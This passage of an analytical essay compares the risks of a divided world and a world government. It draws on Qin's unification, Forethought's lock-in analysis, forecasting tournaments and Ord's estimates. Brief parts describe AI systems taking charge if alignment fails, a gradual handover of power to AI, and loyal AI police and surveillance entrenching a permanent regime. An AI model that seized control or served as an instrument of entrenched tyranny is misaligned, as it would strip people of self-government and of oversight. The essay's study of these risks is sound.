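This works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and are prepared to attack it. The historical evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons. A government that expects its rivals to hesitate again might risk pursuing a dangerous project. Sabotage could also become harder if much of the progress came from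 better software running on ordinary computers, because rivals would not know which data center to attack.

If the threat failed to deter a race, acting on it could start a war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Most of those wars happened before nuclear weapons existed, which gives some hope that leaders would be more careful now. Hendrycks and his coauthors intend the standoff as a temporary measure that gives states an incentive to agree on inspections.

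Forethought suggests that other countries could also keep the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until the leader gave them access to its AI. They would have less leverage against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. Forethought proposes giving outsiders large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty to make desperate measures less tempting.

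### Balances of power that failed

Scholars of international relations have long argued that states tend to arm themselves and form alliances to prevent any one state from dominating. Modern Europe fits this theory well, since coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight other international systems across more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post by a scholar who reviewed four books on the subject, also concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might hold.

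The clearest case is ancient China, which *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) includes as an example of domination prevailing over balance. By the fourth century BCE, seven large states were fighting one another. Qin, in the west, registered its households, conscripted its peasants and promoted soldiers for killing enemies. Its rivals formed several alliances against it, but each state hoped the others would do most of the fighting, and Qin broke the alliances with bribes and separate peace deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered all six rivals, ending with Qi, which had not helped the others.

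Qin's victory lasted 15 years. The First Emperor died in 210 BCE, and according to the traditional histories, two of his officials hid the death, forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself and gave the throne to a younger son. Conscripts rebelled the next year, and their revolt spread to the conquered states, where supporters of the old kingdoms restored them. The dynasty fell in 206 BCE.

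Qin is good evidence that one state can completely defeat its rivals, and that such a victory does not make a regime last. The dynasty fell to a disputed succession, disloyal officials and a revolt that its soldiers could not contain, rather than to a foreign army. The Han dynasty kept much of Qin's bureaucracy and ruled, with one interruption, for about four centuries, and later dynasties reunified China after long periods of division. So a form of rule can outlast the group that imposed it, although restoring it took force each time.

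### How a regime could outlast its founder

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove these weaknesses. They ask what would be technically possible for a regime with uncontested military and economic power, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They also assume that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue their assigned goals. They expect AI systems themselves to end up in charge if people fail at this and deploy powerful AI anyway.

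A leader's death is the simplest weakness for a regime to remove. He could leave power to an AI that had spent years learning what he wanted, and the AI would not age or need an heir. The regime could keep copies in many places so that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all. It could also guard against small errors by having several copies vote. If each copy independently made a mistake 1 percent of the time, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent.

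Preventing rulers from dying would probably not be enough to make a regime permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. This is consistent with Caplan's emphasis on succession, since he was writing about totalitarian regimes, whose leaders more often die in office. But Sandberg's finding suggests that a lasting regime would need obedient servants even more than a long-lived ruler.

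Loyal AI soldiers and police would not change sides or refuse orders, and a general strike would not stop power stations run by AI. The regime could also watch everyone. In 2022, renting computer chips that might match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so assigning one AI watcher to each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone this closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for space.

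The hardest problem is drift, a gradual change in the AI systems' goals. An AI that runs a country must keep learning, and learning may change its goals as it changes people's. The regime could regularly reset its systems to an earlier version and have fresh copies check the decisions of copies that had learned more. If some question kept producing disagreement, it could forbid the question. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that its systems never encountered anything new. Caplan saw a similar advantage in stagnation.

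Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument less certain than the parts about storage and defense. They are most confident that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate and still survive. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays rely on a similar idea. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the weakest points of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it too describes a kind of institution that nobody has built.

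### What could still end it

A regime needs a yearly risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years, by the same arithmetic used earlier for a world dictatorship. No human institution has shown anything near that reliability, so each remaining danger to the regime would have to be extremely unlikely.

The regime's uniformity could endanger it, since a hacker who found a flaw shared by every copy could defeat them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution, and suggest that some hacks might do more harm in a world with centralized power than in a divided one.

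The winners might also turn on one another. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Members who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and if a single country won, its government could stop any faction from breaking away. A group that seized power by coup would lack both safeguards until its members settled whom the AI systems obeyed.

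The regime would probably be most vulnerable in its early years. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant actor to become more stable gradually. It might secure itself for a few decades at first, then for centuries as its technology improved. During the first stage it would still depend partly on people, and it could fall as Qin did. Its rulers might also change their minds, or leave behind rules that later generations could amend. Once the process was complete, the regime would face far fewer threats. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions would not destroy AI systems with their own energy supply, so the remaining threats would be alien civilizations, a catastrophe that struck every copy of those systems at once, and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

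### Whether this is a failure of division

When one faction wins permanently, a divided world ends up under a central authority. We could reasonably count this as a failure of division or of central authority, depending on whether we classify failures by their origin or their outcome.

Defenders of the permanence claim can point out that the loss becomes permanent only when the last rival disappears, and that the world could have recovered at any stage before then. Qin's neighbors could have stopped it in 240 BCE, and in the modern scenario other states could copy the leader's technology, sabotage its data centers or threaten to retaliate. Every step in the argument for a lasting regime assumes uncontested power, and the overview *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel defined lock-in as a central authority run by AGI whose values never change. On this reading, the lesson is to preserve several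 strong powers and distrust any project that promises to end their rivalry.

This reading is right about what makes the result permanent. It is less helpful for choosing between kinds of world, because a world that may be heading toward a single ruler counts as safe under it.

Critics of the claim can reply that a divided world may not stay divided. Nobody can forbid an attempt at domination, and each state that fears losing has a reason to try first. If the chance of someone winning permanently were 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that a society with a steady yearly chance of entering a permanent condition will probably end up in one. Critics can therefore say that if a central authority is likely to appear eventually, designing it would be better than accepting whoever wins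 the race. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, for example, proposes putting the first AGI project under several democratic governments, with fixed shares of the votes and an agreement that expires and has to be renegotiated.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. Deterrence, inspections and the spread of technology could lower it over time, and if it fell fast enough, the total risk would never approach certainty. A guardian would also have some chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and critics would have to show that this chance was lower than the chance of one faction winning without a guardian. Forethought prefers a coalition of governments to a single one in order to lower the risk of tyranny, but once the project controls a superintelligence, an agreement to renegotiate would help only if the members could still enforce it.

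The dispute over labels would matter less if a world could become locked in without a winner. Finnveden and colleagues think this might happen by default once people no longer die of old age, have invented every major technology and can cheaply build AI to serve any goal. Several powers could then each preserve their own system indefinitely, with none able to conquer the others, as Orwell's three states do in Caplan's example. Finnveden and colleagues also count it as lock-in if independent groups settle space in different directions and soon become too far apart for anyone to coordinate them. If some of those groups were cruel to their own people, no central authority would have caused it, and nobody could ever create one to stop them.

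## Estimates of how likely each outcome is

A single case of a divided world failing permanently would refute the strong form of the permanence claim. The weak form, that centralized failures last more often than others, depends on probabilities. The chance of a permanent failure is the product of two factors:

*P*(permanent failure) = *P*(failure) × *P*(it is permanent, if it happens)

The weak form concerns only the second factor, the chance that a failure is permanent. Suppose a divided world had a 20 percent chance of a worldwide disaster this century, and 2 percent of such disasters were permanent. Suppose a world under a central authority had a 2 percent chance of failing, but 20 percent of its failures were permanent. The weak form would be true, because failures under a central authority would be ten times as likely to be permanent. But both worlds would have the same 0.4 percent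 chance of a permanent loss, so the weak form alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### How many catastrophes would be permanent

The most useful numbers for separating the two factors come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on particular risks. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate at predicting events up to about two years ahead. According to Hadshar, who reported on the AI forecasts with the institute, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

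The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction. Together, these estimates imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
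| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. The shares in the last column are approximate because they compare two medians, which may come from different people.

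A nuclear war that left survivors could still cause a permanent loss, since they might never rebuild. According to 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez puts the chance of not recovering at about 3 to 10 percent after a disaster that kills at least 90 percent of people. If every nuclear catastrophe that left survivors were that severe, unrecovered collapse would add between 0.12 and 0.39 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss by 2100, bringing the total to between 0.19 and 0.47 percent. If no such war destroyed industrial civilization everywhere, the total would stay at 0.074 percent. The real figure should be in between, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity could leave many countries with working industries.

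### The published estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The most likely cause he named was unaligned AI, at one in ten. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he reconsidered four of the risks but gave no new numbers, because he had usually rounded the originals to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions path. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was also due to expire in 2026, and funding for arms control had collapsed. He saw many changes affecting pandemic and AI risk, but no clear overall increase or decrease.

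The US Congress also asked for an assessment of such risks over the next 30 years. In the resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, which they called deeply uncertain and dependent on human decisions. They reported that existing estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent.

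In *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours guesses that war has a 0.05 to 2 percent chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. In a passage he quoted on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

| Cause | Source and date | Period | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
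|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 3.3% |
| Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.074% |
| Nuclear war | Willis and colleagues, 2024 | To 2100 | Any nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% |
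| Any war | 80,000 Hours | Next century | Existential catastrophe directly due to war | 0.05–2% |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% |
| AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.38% |
| AI | Experts, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 3% |
| World tyranny | Caplan, 2008 | Next 1,000 years | Emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% |
| All causes | Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 16.7% |
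| All causes | Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 1% |
| All causes | Experts, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 6% |

Most of these figures are dated. The tournament's results were published in a journal in 2025, but the forecasters made their last changes in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before scientists warned about mirror bacteria. Neither Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics nor the superforecasters' reflects that warning, so it cannot explain why the two differ by a factor of about 330.

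### Why the numbers are weak

Geologists can estimate from the deposits of past eruptions that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years. No global civilization has ever permanently collapsed or lost control to AI, so forecasters have no similar record to work from. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within two years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on how well anyone predicts over much longer periods, and argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk are reliable.

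Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with rewards for persuading one another, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Strong evidence should have brought them closer together. Estimates from outside the tournament vary even more. Among the estimates of AI risk that Hadshar lists, the lowest is 0.0005 percent by 2120, and Ord's 10 percent is 20,000 times as high.

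Selection may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

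The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, the public's estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate tenfold.

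The estimates also use different definitions. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which surveyed experts and superforecasters, defines a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's threshold was about 80 times as high. Ord's estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so we should expect them to be higher than the tournament's extinction figures.

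Ord's categories also fit the four outcomes badly. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he has no separate figure for dystopia. He groups it with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments as "other" human-made risks, and gives the whole group a chance of about one in 50. It is also unclear whether his 10 percent for "unaligned AI" covers a gradual handover of power to AI systems, which would be a failure of a divided world, or an AI that faithfully obeys a tyrant, which would probably produce a central authority. The figure therefore can't be divided between those two outcomes.

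### What forecasters assume about who governs

Even a perfectly defined estimate would be hard to use here if it left open who governs the world. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the world stays divided until 2100 and a 5 percent chance that it unites. The overall chance of extinction is then

*P*(extinction) = 0.95 × *P*(extinction, if divided) + 0.05 × *P*(extinction, if united)

The superforecasters' total of 1 percent gives almost no information about how dangerous a united world would be. It is equally compatible with a 1.05 percent risk in a divided world and none in a united one, or with no risk in a divided world and a 20 percent risk in a united one.

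Forecasters can answer conditional questions. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction was by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. With that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because only some participants answered. A similar question about a world government would be a much better test of the permanence claim.

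A few existing estimates apply mainly to either a divided or a unified world. Great powers can fight one another only in a divided world, so the 80,000 Hours range of 0.05 to 2 percent mostly measures a risk that comes from division. Caplan's estimate of 5 percent over a thousand years measures a risk that comes from unity, because a totalitarian world state requires a unified world. If that risk were the same in every century, it would be about 0.5 percent per century, which falls inside the range for war.

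The estimate for war in that comparison excludes indirect effects, such as countries neglecting safety while they race to build a weapon or an advanced AI. Caplan's estimate covers all futures, including those in which the world never unites. If the chance of unity were 50 percent, his estimate would imply a 10 percent chance of a lasting tyranny in a united world, or about 1 percent per century. He also counts a regime that collapses after 1,200 years, which would not be a permanent loss if humanity recovered afterwards. On these figures, either danger could be larger.

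### Whether a world government would lower the risk

Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, the risk of extinction is unusually high now, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. If Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century applied to every century, the chance of an existential catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 percent. Anyone who expects humanity to have a long future therefore needs a reason to think the risk will fall.

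Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, define a world system of governance as global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and make international cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a closely connected union like the European Union. They argue that it would reduce extinction risk in three ways.

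First, a central authority would make war between great powers less likely, and its supporters think only such a war could involve enough weapons to threaten extinction. Second, it would end the competition that leads states to build dangerous technology carelessly. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax. Third, it would help countries act together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment and withheld data, and both could be disastrous in a deadlier outbreak. If the authority could tax or sanction countries, it could also stop them from leaving others to pay for prevention.

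Jebari and Adler argue that a central authority will probably emerge, since several theories of international relations predict it. According to these theories, nuclear weapons make independence more dangerous, trade makes war more expensive, and democracies rarely fight one another. The political scientist Alexander Wendt expects a world state within about 200 years because he thinks nothing else could guarantee every people the recognition they want. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks a world government is infeasible because states won't give up their sovereignty and oceans make global conquest too hard. Jebari and Adler reply that modern fleets, drones and cyberweapons have made oceans a weaker barrier.

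The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection. The US government already has reason to protect its own citizens, who are about 4 percent of humanity. A world government would have reason to protect everyone, but that would make the incentive to prevent extinction only about twenty times stronger, which he thinks is too little to reassure anyone who considers the risk high. Jebari and Adler reply that a world system would mainly help by changing how states behave toward one another. This is a good reply, because two governments that both want to survive can still end up in an arms race.

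Their case is weaker on how large and how lasting the reduction would be. They say its size is difficult to predict, and it greatly affects the long-run risk. If a world system appeared after 200 years and halved Ord's risk from then on, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would fall from 84 percent to 65 percent. If it removed the risk completely, the chance would still be 31 percent, because the risk in the first two centuries would be unchanged.

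Part of the argument is also true by definition, since institutions count as a world system only if they greatly reduce the risk of war, which real institutions might not do. As evidence that a world system would last, Jebari and Adler mostly cite theorists who believe it would. Wendt argues that a state that recognizes everyone as equals leaves nobody with a grievance worth fighting over, but his argument would not apply to a world state that oppressed people.

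The paper considers only extinction, so it leaves out permanent tyranny, the main danger Caplan and Somin see in a world government. Its argument also supports a union of states as much as a central authority. One such union it discusses, proposed by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use nuclear weapons, so that no single ruler controlled them.

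### What a world government would still be exposed to

According to *Singleton*, a world government would turn wars between states into conflicts between interest groups inside one state, which are generally less dangerous. That is true of most political disputes, but the Taiping civil war in nineteenth-century China probably killed at least 20 million people, about as many as the First World War. A world government could also lose control of its nuclear weapons in a civil war, and any resulting nuclear winter would be as severe as one after a war between states.

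A world government would have little reason to develop biological weapons for use against a rival, which would remove one source of engineered pandemics. Laboratory accidents and individual attackers would remain. A world government could also ban mirror bacteria everywhere. But if it kept borders open during an outbreak, no island could protect itself by closing its own, as eastern Samoa did.

A world government would also be under less pressure to hand its army to AI systems, because no rival would be doing so. Its companies would still compete, however, and could push people out of the economy as they do in Critch's story. If officials relied on a single AI system, a fault in that system would affect the whole world at once. Hanson also worries that a world government might cause its own civilization to end, even without an attacker.

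AI matters most in this comparison because it is the largest named risk in both Ord's list and the tournament's extinction forecasts. Jebari and Adler expect a world system to reduce this risk by ending the arms race and making global regulation possible. That would help most if the danger comes from rushed development, and much less if nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what people want, because a single cautious project could then fail for the same reason as several hurried ones.
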